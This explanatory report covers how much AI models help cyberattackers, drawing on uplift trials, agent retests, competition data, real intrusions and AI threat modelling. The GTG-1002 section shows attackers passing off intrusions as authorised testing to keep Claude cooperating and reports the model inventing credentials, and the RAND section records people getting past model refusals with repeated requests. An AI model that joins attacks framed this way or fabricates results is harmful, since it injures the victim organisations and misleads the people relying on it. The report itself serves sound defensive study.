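Linux maintainers provide evidence independent of the companies. InfoQ (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, as saying that "the world switched" about a month earlier and that the reports are now real. Another maintainer, Willy Tarreau, said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Maintainers have to deal with every false report, so they would quickly notice if the flaws were imaginary. However, their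 accounts are mainly about finding flaws and provide little evidence about linking them into chains.

A researcher at Hacktron asked Claude Opus, a public model, to build an exploit chain against an outdated copy of Chrome's engine inside a chat application. The application's main window had no sandbox, so two flaws were enough, and both were already public. The model succeeded after a week, at a cost of $2,283 and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. He didn't explain any exploitation techniques to it, but he repeatedly had to notice when it was stuck and restart it. An attacker would still have needed another flaw to deliver the exploit through the application. The test supports the claim that public models can chain flaws in old software, although this one still needed a patient and knowledgeable supervisor.

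## Trials of how much AI helps human attackers

People and AI models built the chains against Chrome together, but nobody repeated the work without the models, so the only baseline is Dolan-Gavitt's estimate of how long such a chain used to take. To measure properly how much AI helps, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same attack without AI. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, ran such a trial for AISI and found little clear benefit from the models of 2025. By April 2026, an AI agent could solve all the trial's challenges with almost no human help.

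### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised trial, participants chosen at random get the AI model. The rest form a control group, which attempts the same tasks in the same time, usually with ordinary internet access. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that AI use and good performance can occur together without one causing the other.

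Early studies were less rigorous. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a Meta study in which 62 employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Everyone used AI second, so practice, tiredness or an easier second challenge could have affected the results as much as the model did. However, Meta did separate the 31 offensive security experts from the other participants, and it scored four stages: exploring the network, identifying a possible vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges.

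Scoring by stage is useful because few participants complete a whole chain, but analysts have to count everyone who started. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people without AI pass the first stage and 10 go on to pass the second. With AI, 50 out of 100 pass the first stage and 20 go on to pass the second. Twice as many people passed both stages with AI, but the success rate among those who reached the second stage fell from 50% to 40% because AI helped weaker participants get that far. An analyst who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that AI hindered the participants.

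Researchers can express uplift in percentage points or as a ratio, and the choice can change which group appears to gain most. If AI raises success from 2% to 8% among novices and from 40% to 60% among technicians, the technicians gain more in percentage points (20 against 6), but the novices gain more as a ratio (4 against 1.5). An analyst can estimate the number of extra break-ins by multiplying each group's gain in percentage points by its size. If there are ten times as many novices as technicians, the novices account for three times as many extra break-ins.

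It is hard to keep a control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, notes that search engines increasingly include AI and that participants may use a commercial chatbot after hours. They may also share information with people in the other group. All of this makes the measured uplift too small. Volunteers also have different incentives from criminals, and may give up on a problem that a criminal would pursue for weeks.

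Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials in cybersecurity and other fields. The difficulties they identified include wide variation in people's skill with AI and rapid changes in the models. A trial that takes months to run and publish may therefore describe models that attackers have already stopped using.

### RAND's trial of 2025 models

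*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND's trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants were either novices or people with technical skills, because AISI wanted to know about attackers below expert level. Half had chatbot access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three end-to-end attack chains.

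The differences in chain completion rates with and without AI were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

A large effect may still produce a result that is not statistically significant. Suppose that 80 novices took part, half of them with AI, and that AI raised completion from 20% to 38%. The 95% interval for the uplift would run from about −1 to 37 points, so AI might have had no effect or might have nearly tripled the success rate. Researchers would need about 190 novices to detect that gain reliably. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard for new causal claims, under which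 chance would produce a false positive in only one trial in 200. Meeting that standard would require about 325 novices, more than twice the number of people in the whole trial. Detecting a 5-point gain among technical participants, from 40% to 45%, would require about 3,000 people even under the usual standard.

RAND found evidence that novices gained more from AI, but rightly calls it "limited". The results for the harder chains show more clearly that the chatbots of 2025 did not put them within reach of this kind of attacker. But when nearly everyone fails, completion rates can't show whether AI brought people closer to success.

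Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both, and they advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. But help at the start has a limited effect on how many people complete a whole chain. If twice as many people pass the first stage but only one in a thousand passes the last, completions double but remain very rare. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly produce many more successful attacks.

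Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If slow participants who would otherwise have given up finish with AI's help, their times raise the average completion time, even if AI helped everyone.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those, or about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, which is the right measure for judging a publicly sold product. The result probably understates what the same people could do with an equally capable model that never refuses.

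### The retest with agents

RAND published the trial in May 2026 and a very different result four weeks later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and programs itself. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung. People in the trial had worked on the harder challenges for up to eight hours and almost always failed.

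The retest measured what the agents could do, not how much they help human attackers. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves, so the claim that novices could do the same is an inference, though a reasonable one because the instructions required no expertise. The main remaining obstacle is installing and running the tool, which some people would find daunting, but a chatbot can help with that.

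In one case, a model used the progress that a different model had already made on the target, so its time and cost understate what the attack would take from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues see a practical danger in this, because an agent could also exploit what an earlier intruder left behind on a partly repaired system.

The two findings are compatible because RAND changed both the models and the way people used them. A person attacking with a chatbot has to describe the situation, understand the advice, carry it out and report what happened. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a novice may not notice. An agent tries a command itself, reads the result and corrects its mistakes. The retest cannot show how much of the improvement came from switching to agents and how much from stronger models.

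For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 participants in a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges, then analysed the 2,299 messages in their conversations. Poor prompts and missing context often held participants back more than the model's reasoning did. Novices were prone to "answer shopping", repeating a request in the hope of a better reply. Many participants complained of refusals and faulty reasoning, but agents working on the same challenges did not have the same problems.

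Tang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of agent software and Claude models. The best scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32. Picking the best of twelve afterwards overstates the agents' performance against the human teams, which had only one attempt each. The assistant also offered a range of models, so participants were not always using the same models as the agents. With weaker models, all the agent software performed similarly badly, so the choice of model still mattered a great deal.

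The study also suggests that trials need to sort people by AI experience as well as hacking skill. Some participants who knew little about hacking but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while some with more hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. These groups were very small, so the evidence is tentative. If the pattern holds, two trials of hacking novices could find quite different uplift because one happened to recruit better AI users.

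When an agent does the whole task, uplift depends mainly on whether a person can get the agent running. Suppose that a share *s* of novices can do so, that the agent then succeeds with probability *a*, and that the other novices succeed unaided with probability *h*. The uplift is then *s*(*a* − *h*). With *s* = 60%, *a* = 95% and *h* = 2%, the uplift is about 56 percentage points. If easier installation raises *s* to 90%, the uplift rises to about 84 points with the same model. The person's hacking skill hardly affects the result, unless an expert can help the agent when it gets stuck.

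*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends, with good reason, that developers report three scores: for people alone, for AI alone and for the two together. If AI alone does best, people are holding the model back. A trial that compares only people with and without AI would miss this and could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### What competition results add

Hack The Box, which runs security training and competitions, has data on far more people than RAND does, but the data are observational because teams chose whether to use AI. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition held in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 were human-only.

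| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Weaker teams seem to have gained most in the number of challenges solved, but the strongest gained most in speed, so accounts of the competition differ. Hack The Box said in a press release that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges but that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, described "weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams", which fits their speed but not the number of challenges they solved. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams as a whole were slightly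 slower, which contradicts the organiser's figure of 1.4 times faster.

None of these figures can establish whether AI helps weak or strong hackers more, because Hack The Box grouped the teams by their final ranking. A team of novices with an excellent agent might finish in the top 5% and count as elite. RAND's skill tiers are much better suited to this question because they reflect what people could do without AI.

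The 3.2 also depends on how Hack The Box calculated it. The company averaged the ratios for each challenge so that challenges many teams attempted would not dominate. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. If 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 1.5 and 8, which average 4.75. But the AI teams in this example would have solved only about 1.6 times as many challenges per team.

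The percentage-point gap and the ratio also move in opposite directions in the real data. On the easiest challenges, AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human teams 19.1%. On the next level, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The gap shrank from 23.5 points to 14.2, but the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4. Hack The Box's conclusion that AI's advantage peaked on medium challenges refers to the ratio.

NeuroGrid's organiser gave every team the same challenges and the same time but did not control who used AI, though the report calls the event a "controlled comparison". A team that can connect an agent to a competition platform may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, so it might have done better even without the agent. This self-selection probably inflates the AI teams' advantage across the whole field. AI was not necessary to do well, since the best human-only team solved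 all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

A later competition shows self-selection more plainly. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in its 2026 event for company teams, 17 of the top 25 had registered an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75. Agents may have helped teams reach the top, or the best teams may have adopted them soonest, and the organiser acknowledges that the association does not prove cause. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* favours the second explanation, observing that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. The agents earned only 4.6% of all points, which supports this explanation. However, that figure covers only registered agent accounts, so it would miss answers that people got from a chatbot and submitted themselves.

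The median solve came 26.1 hours into the 2024 competition and 13.8 hours into the 2026 one. This comparison doesn't settle how much AI helped either, because about four-fifths of the drop had already happened by 2025, and the challenges and entrants also changed.

### What no trial has measured

It is unknown how much late-2026 models help human attackers. AISI's test on Zero Energy used such models, but they worked alone, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The test shows that a person may need to contribute very little, but not how often novices would succeed in setting up such an attack or how much further an expert could take it.

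Control groups without AI are also becoming harder to recruit. *Cyborg evals* cites a METR survey from February 2026 in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they held back some tasks from a study because they didn't want to do them without AI. *Cyborg evals* proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. This would measure the uplift from the newer models rather than the total uplift from AI, which is more useful to a company about to release a model because attackers already have the current ones.

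Research on exploit chains most needs trials with experts. RAND deliberately studied less skilled people, and Meta's 31 experts used a 2024 model for an hour. Advanced chains take so long to build that a proper trial would be extremely expensive. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a Chrome chain takes two to three person-years, so 20 teams working without AI would need 40 to 60 person-years in total to build one each. Researchers could instead give experts single links, such as escaping a sandbox from a known starting point, but this would not test how they choose which flaws to join.

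No one has measured uplift against a target whose defenders respond, either. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are now necessary, though they are more expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Defenders also use AI, and tests of attackers alone leave out that benefit. A trial could randomly give AI to the attackers, the defenders, both or neither, which would show how much of the attackers' uplift remains when the defenders have AI too.

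## AI-built chains in real attacks

Real attacks involve actual criminals, victims and defenders, which the uplift trials lacked. But researchers don't record real attacks from the attacker's side, so investigators have to work out afterwards whether an AI model took part and what it did. Since late 2025, investigators have found good evidence that AI agents carry out long stretches of real intrusions, but much less evidence that models discover how to join several software flaws, as models did in the Chrome demonstrations.

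### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

An AI company's account logs are usually the best evidence of what a model did, because they record the attacker's requests and the model's replies. They can also reveal an attack before it starts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a Chinese espionage group that tried to build an automated attack framework with Google's Gemini. Google saw only attempts to build it and disabled the group's accounts and other assets. However, the logs cover only the company's own service, so they may contain an exploit without showing whether it worked on the victim's network. An attacker who runs a model on their own machine leaves no such logs.

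Investigators also find servers that attackers have left open to the internet. These may hold instructions for agents, exploit code and stolen data. Such files are strong evidence of what the attacker had prepared, but weaker evidence of what the AI achieved, since the attacker may have stolen the data in some other way. Google found one server with instruction and knowledge files for agents, and shortly afterwards the same server was running a dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. The dashboard shows that the operation was real, but not how much of the theft the agents carried out.

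Decoy machines record attack tools in use, but they reveal much less about who is running them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded agents from ARTEX, a freely available framework for AI-run network attacks, between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Amazon concluded with only moderate confidence that groups linked to China were responsible.

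The exploit itself can also be evidence that attackers used AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit got past two-factor authentication, a second check at login, in a popular administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own mistakes probably got in the way. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* uses the more cautious phrase "we believe". Even a firm finding that criminals used AI to develop an exploit doesn't show that a model chose the targets or launched an attack.

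Speed is the weakest clue, because ordinary scripts are also fast. Suppose attackers use AI agents in 30% of intrusions, and 60% of those intrusions are very fast, compared with 20% of the others. A very fast intrusion then has a 56% chance of involving an agent (0.18 out of 0.32). If investigators also find a trace in the code that appears in half of the AI cases and 5% of the others, the chance rises to 93%, assuming the two clues are independent. Together, the clues are convincing evidence that an agent was involved, but they don't show which parts of the attack it carried out.

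### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed unusual activity that led it to discover an espionage campaign, which it disclosed in November. It calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. According to Fox News' *Chinese hackers turned AI tools into an automated attack machine*, the attackers used Claude Code against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and broke into a small number of them.

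Claude mapped the victims' networks, researched vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected login credentials and used them to reach more machines. It then sorted the stolen data by value and documented the operation for later use. AISI simulates this kind of chain across a network in The Last Ones. People built the framework that directed Claude. They also disguised the work as authorised security testing and approved the major decisions.

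Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but that figure depends heavily on what counts as work. If a model sends 9,000 requests and people make ten decisions about where to go next, the model has taken nearly all the actions, but the attack might have failed without those decisions. People also had to catch Claude's mistakes. Claude sometimes invented credentials, which fail as soon as someone tries them, and sometimes presented public information as secret, which is harder to notice.

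Outside experts disputed the account. Dan Tentler, of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to cooperate so reliably when everyone else got refusals and made-up answers. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces other organisations could look for in their own systems. He also thought the techniques were ordinary and already detectable.

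Tentler's objection is much weaker than it was in 2025. In RAND's retest and on Zero Energy, agents completed long attacks with almost no help, so it is no longer surprising that a model could do most of the work. But this doesn't confirm that Claude did 80–90% of the work in 2025, and Beaumont's objection still applies, because only Anthropic has the logs. The low number of break-ins is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the same group would have broken into more or fewer of the 30 organisations without Claude.

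### A server that turned patches into attacks

In September 2026 Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets. The closest case was a campaign in the second quarter, in which an attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of other people's credentials. The attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign with AI in under six hours. AI agents ran the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, but a person had written their instructions.

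Two months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported that attackers had crossed this line. The evidence was an exposed server that held a system called exploit_agent. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch repaired, writes an exploit and launches it, all without needing human approval.

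The server also held data stolen from victims. Scripts on it could explore a victim's network, guess passwords and install webshells (hidden programs for controlling a web server from outside). One script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. Comments in a settings file were in Russian, and the data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. One comment described the system as a "pilot", so Google may have found it at an early stage.

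Accounts of the discovery differ in how much they claim. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* and Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026) both present it as a completed attack. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* is more careful, noting that Google gives no number of victims, does not name the operator, and does not explicitly connect any exploit from the system with the stolen data. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the Google analysts behind the report, goes further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example Google has identified of an attacker using AI to automate the whole process "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Google may well have unpublished evidence for this. Outsiders can be fairly sure of the description that Craig Costello,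 a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, gives in the same article: an attacker had set up a system to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

As NDTV explains, the vulnerabilities were flaws that the makers had already found and fixed, although Rediff writes that the system "independently discovered" them. Brumley and colleagues had automated the step from patch to exploit long before language models could do it, but the new system also launches the attack. It automates a sequence of tasks, but nothing Google found shows that it links one flaw to another. The presence of scripts for later stages also doesn't show that the AI ran them.

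Google has a commercial interest in the subject, and its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, also advertises its AI defence product. But Google said in September that it had seen no such system, which gives some reason to trust its November statement, because a company that only wanted to alarm customers could have made the claim earlier.

### Agent frameworks against live targets

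The evidence for attacks with ready-made agent frameworks is broader, since several organisations have reported them. Many of these frameworks began as tools for authorised security testing. TechRadar reports that Google confirmed the use of two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, against live targets. Attackers used CAIRN in intrusions against organisations including American aerospace companies. Between late August and early October, one attacker used a modified PentAGI to look for weaknesses in organisations across Asia, though this does not show that the attacker broke into any of them.

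ARTEX has drawn the most attention. It appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports an FBI warning that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the victim. ARTEX's developer, who denied involvement in the attacks, withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. ARTEX connects to models from various companies, and most of the attacker-run copies that investigators analysed used Chinese models, partly because they were cheap. American AI companies therefore have no logs of much of this activity.

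Reports of the damage often mix up attempted and successful break-ins. The table separates them, using figures mainly from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| Attackers or incident | Targets | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise, October | More than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
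| South Korean banks | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

Infosecurity Magazine writes that the ConnectWise attack "enabled access" to the 2,250 systems, but the FBI statement in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* refers only to "attempted authentication", and confirmed compromises make up about 7% of the total. The Vapor Panda figures conflict more seriously. iAfrica and The Vanguard USA both cite the security company CrowdStrike, but iAfrica reports nine breached organisations and The Vanguard USA reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The difference is large, though one figure may count machines or websites and the other whole organisations.

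The harm is serious even by the lower figures. Agents let a group attack many more targets without adding staff, so the group can do well even if few attacks succeed.

Frameworks like this also make it harder to judge an attacker's skill. Investigators have often taken a long intrusion that uses many techniques as a sign of an experienced team. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, so the variety of techniques may now reflect the software rather than its user. RAND's retest makes the claim plausible, though neither RAND nor the FBI measured how often beginners succeed. Costello thinks state-backed groups still have an advantage in long, carefully targeted operations. If he is right, patience and choice of target may be better signs of skill than the number of techniques.

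### The PaperCut attacks

In August 2026 attackers combined two flaws in PaperCut, an Australian program that manages office printers, to run commands on print servers without logging in. TechRadar, citing the security company GreyNoise, reported that the campaign began four days after the flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. Within minutes of getting in, the attacker could become a domain administrator, with control over a company's whole Windows network. The campaign involved both kinds of chain, first between flaws in one program and then across many machines.

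This attack would be the best real example of an AI-built chain if investigators were sure that AI had built it. TechRadar reports only that the attacker "likely" used AI to build and test exploits and to compile a list of targets, while Information Age presents the use of AI as a fact. The flaws were also public by the time of the attack, so a model could have written the exploit without discovering that they worked together.

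The evidence of AI use is stronger for one PaperCut attacker. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, published by the security company Hunt.io in October, describes an exposed server with instructions for AI agents, exploit code and signs of victims in more than 45 countries. The server is good evidence that this attacker used AI, but it does not show who or what was behind the campaign that GreyNoise saw, because several groups often exploit the same flaws once they are public.

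### Speed at the expense of stealth

Google says that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Their heavy traffic and the recognisable traces they leave in code help defenders detect them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google has already written detection rules for ARTEX. Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, says that unfamiliar tools, unusual access to data and sudden changes in activity can reveal an attacker who has valid credentials.

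Noise matters less to an attacker who finishes quickly. Suppose an alarm goes off ten minutes after an intruder gets in, and the security team needs four hours to respond. The team will stop a person who takes two days to work through the network, but an agent that needs three hours will finish before the team acts. If software can disconnect the affected machine within half an hour of the alarm, the agent's noise becomes a weakness. Haigh's point that such attacks are detectable is therefore most reassuring for organisations that respond automatically.

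The observation may also partly reflect which attacks investigators find. If half of all AI attackers were noisy, and defenders caught 80% of them but only 10% of the quiet ones, eight out of nine known cases would be noisy. Irregular's tests provide some independent support for Google, since GPT-6 Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection. According to TechRadar, Google expects espionage groups that depend on secrecy to use the frameworks selectively for now, but also expects stealth to improve and sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months of its November report.

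### Why the field looks less advanced than the laboratory

In laboratory tests, the strongest models find zero-days and escape browser sandboxes. In real attacks, attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", says Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. This difference doesn't mean that the laboratory results are exaggerated, because an attacker has little reason to pay for a new browser chain when an old flaw or a stolen password will work. Many attackers also use cheaper models than the ones with the best test results.

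The costs that laboratories publish are a poor guide to what attackers pay, because attackers can steal access to AI models. Criminals break into companies' cloud accounts to use or resell this access, and Help Net Security reports that fraudulent charges reached $1 million in the worst cases. OpenAI's run against Linux cost a similar amount, about $1.2 million, although the stolen access was not necessarily to models as capable or as free of safeguards.

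Exploits that do not work would score zero on a benchmark, but in the field they can still create work for defenders. After PHP's developers patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of proofs of concept that did not work appeared online, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Defenders had to check them all. If there were 300 and each took 20 minutes, that would be 100 hours of work.

Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but so may better detection, and a single month is weak evidence because the 2026 average was only 11 a month. There may also be no attackers without AI left to compare against, since Hultquist says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI "in some capacity". The evidence also excludes successful attacks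 that nobody detects, which may include the most skilful uses of AI.

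## AI in threat modelling and repair

Most attackers use known flaws that nobody has fixed, so defenders need to work out which flaws matter most and repair them quickly. AI models can help with both by drafting threat models in minutes instead of weeks and by finding and patching flaws in bulk. But studies of AI threat modelling have mostly assessed whether the drafts look plausible, not whether the attack routes they describe work. Models also now report flaws faster than maintainers can repair them.

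### From a design to a ranked list of repairs

Auspex, the system from JP Morgan Chase, starts from a diagram or written description of a system. ThreatForest, which Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) of Amazon Web Services present in *THREATFOREST*, starts from an application's source code. Between them, they cover the main steps of building a threat model:

1. **Read the design.** The model describes the system's components, how they connect, how users log in and where data goes.
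2. **List assets and trust boundaries.** Assets are the things worth protecting. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. Auspex has the model describe these boundaries and the system's entry points, then list the components that the analysis must cover.
3. **Propose routes.** ThreatForest's model writes each threat in a fixed pattern: who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do with it and what harm follows. It then builds an attack tree for each threat.
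4. **Link the steps to known techniques.** ThreatForest matches each step to an entry in a catalogue such as ATT&CK, which tells defenders how to detect it.
5. **Rank the repairs.** ThreatForest suggests a countermeasure for each technique, labels it as anything from a quick win to a long-term project, and estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each step.
6. **Have people check the result.** ThreatForest can pause three times before it builds the trees, so that people can correct its description of the system, answer its questions, and remove, reorder or add threats.

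The early checks matter because a mistake in the first step affects everything after it. Ordinary programs also check each stage, for example by rejecting a threat that refers to a component the application doesn't have, though they cannot detect false claims that are well formed.

In one test, ThreatForest analysed a chatbot application and suggested that an insider with database access could read stored conversations and copy out personal data. It recommended giving each part of the application access only to the tables it needs. The owner can easily check a suggestion like this by looking at the permissions.

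ThreatForest builds its attack trees separately and at the same time, so it cannot use findings about one threat when it analyses another. If one stolen account lets an attacker both copy data and gain more privileges, the account appears in two unconnected trees. An attack chain may start in one tree and finish in the other, and somebody still has to notice the connection.

### What the studies measured

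Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex with GPT-4 Turbo on eight real banking systems. The expert who had already modelled each system by hand judged the new threat scenarios for it. The experts considered 142 of the 246 scenarios realistic (58%) and called 85 false positives (35%), with 16 scenarios in both groups. An expert therefore had to discard about 11 of the 31 scenarios for a typical system, which is little work for a draft that takes minutes to produce.

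The study doesn't show what Auspex missed. Crossman and colleagues could not use the manual threat models as a reference because the bank's experts do not write them in a standard form. A list could contain only realistic threats and still omit the most dangerous route.

The experts could also correct the STRIDE categories that Auspex had assigned, but for seven of the eight systems they changed nothing. Two studies of threats to 5G mobile networks give reason to doubt that the lack of changes means the categories were correct.

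In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to classify six threats. A threat can belong to several of the six STRIDE categories, so each model made 36 yes-or-no decisions. Average accuracy was 63% with a plain request and 71% when the models also had examples and internet search. The correct answer was "no" in 22 of the 36 cases, so answering "no" every time would have scored 61%.

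The models often missed what a threat could lead to. They classified eavesdropping as information disclosure, but rarely as spoofing or tampering, although an attacker can replay intercepted traffic to do both. Finding attack chains requires recognizing such connections. Other errors are more debatable. When an attacker impersonated part of the network, the models classified this as spoofing, but the reference answer was information disclosure because the user's data leaks. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their reference classification may not be the only valid one.

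Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, gave the same six threats to eight small open models in 52 configurations. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of chosen categories that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of correct categories that the model chose):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

They then multiplied the score by the share of usable answers. The best configuration chose 18 categories, including 11 of the 14 correct ones, and scored 68.75%. Choosing every category would score 56%, and only 8 of the 52 configurations did better. Models with extra training on security or telecommunications texts did not consistently outperform general ones, and no model ever expressed uncertainty. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that the gains from larger models are too small and inconsistent for reliable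 threat modelling.

The conclusion comes from a very small test of six threats and applies to models with one to eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than those that build exploit chains. Small models still matter because an organisation that does not want to send its designs to an AI company may run one on its own computers.

Neither study proves that Auspex's categories were wrong. But the bank's experts saw the model's answers before giving their own, and people often accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. Asking the experts to classify each threat first would have been a better test.

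Leo and colleagues tested ThreatForest on seven sample applications, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also asked the same model to produce a whole threat model in a single request. In the table, 0.5 means "acceptable" and 0.75 means "good". The score for technique links is instead the share of links that the graders found defensible.

| Measure | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threat descriptions | 0.63 | 0.71 |
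| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Links to known techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps per application | About 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

ThreatForest was much more thorough, but its individual suggestions were mostly no better. Its links to known techniques scored badly because a small language model chose them by comparing the wording of each step with that of the catalogue. When Claude named the techniques directly, the share of defensible links more than doubled. Assuming the single request linked every step, it produced about 55 defensible links and 32 bad ones, compared with about 70 and 170 for ThreatForest. A reviewer using ThreatForest would have to sort through far more errors to gain about 15 good links.

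These errors may also affect the ranking of routes, because ThreatForest uses the similarity scores when estimating how likely an attacker is to reach each step. These estimates therefore look more precise than they are.

AI models also did the grading. Three scored each item, and a fourth could lower the scores but not raise them. A judge from a different model family was within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of a sample, but matched it exactly only about half the time. People could review the grades afterwards, but the published scores do not depend on their review. The scores therefore mainly show how highly other models rate ThreatForest's output. Leo and colleagues did not test whether any of the routes worked against a running application.

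### Testing a threat model with a real chain

A threat model is a set of claims about which routes exist and which barriers hold. An AI agent can test these claims by attacking a copy of the system. If it reaches the goal, the route exists and every barrier along it has failed. One barrier that failed was the one around Zero Energy's internal systems, which AISI had misconfigured.

A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a route works, and that an agent would complete a working route in 60% of its runs. After five failed runs, the chance that the route works falls to about 1%. But if 30% of working routes require something the agent can never do, the chance is still 23% after five failures. A team should therefore not remove a route from its threat model just because one AI model could not complete it.

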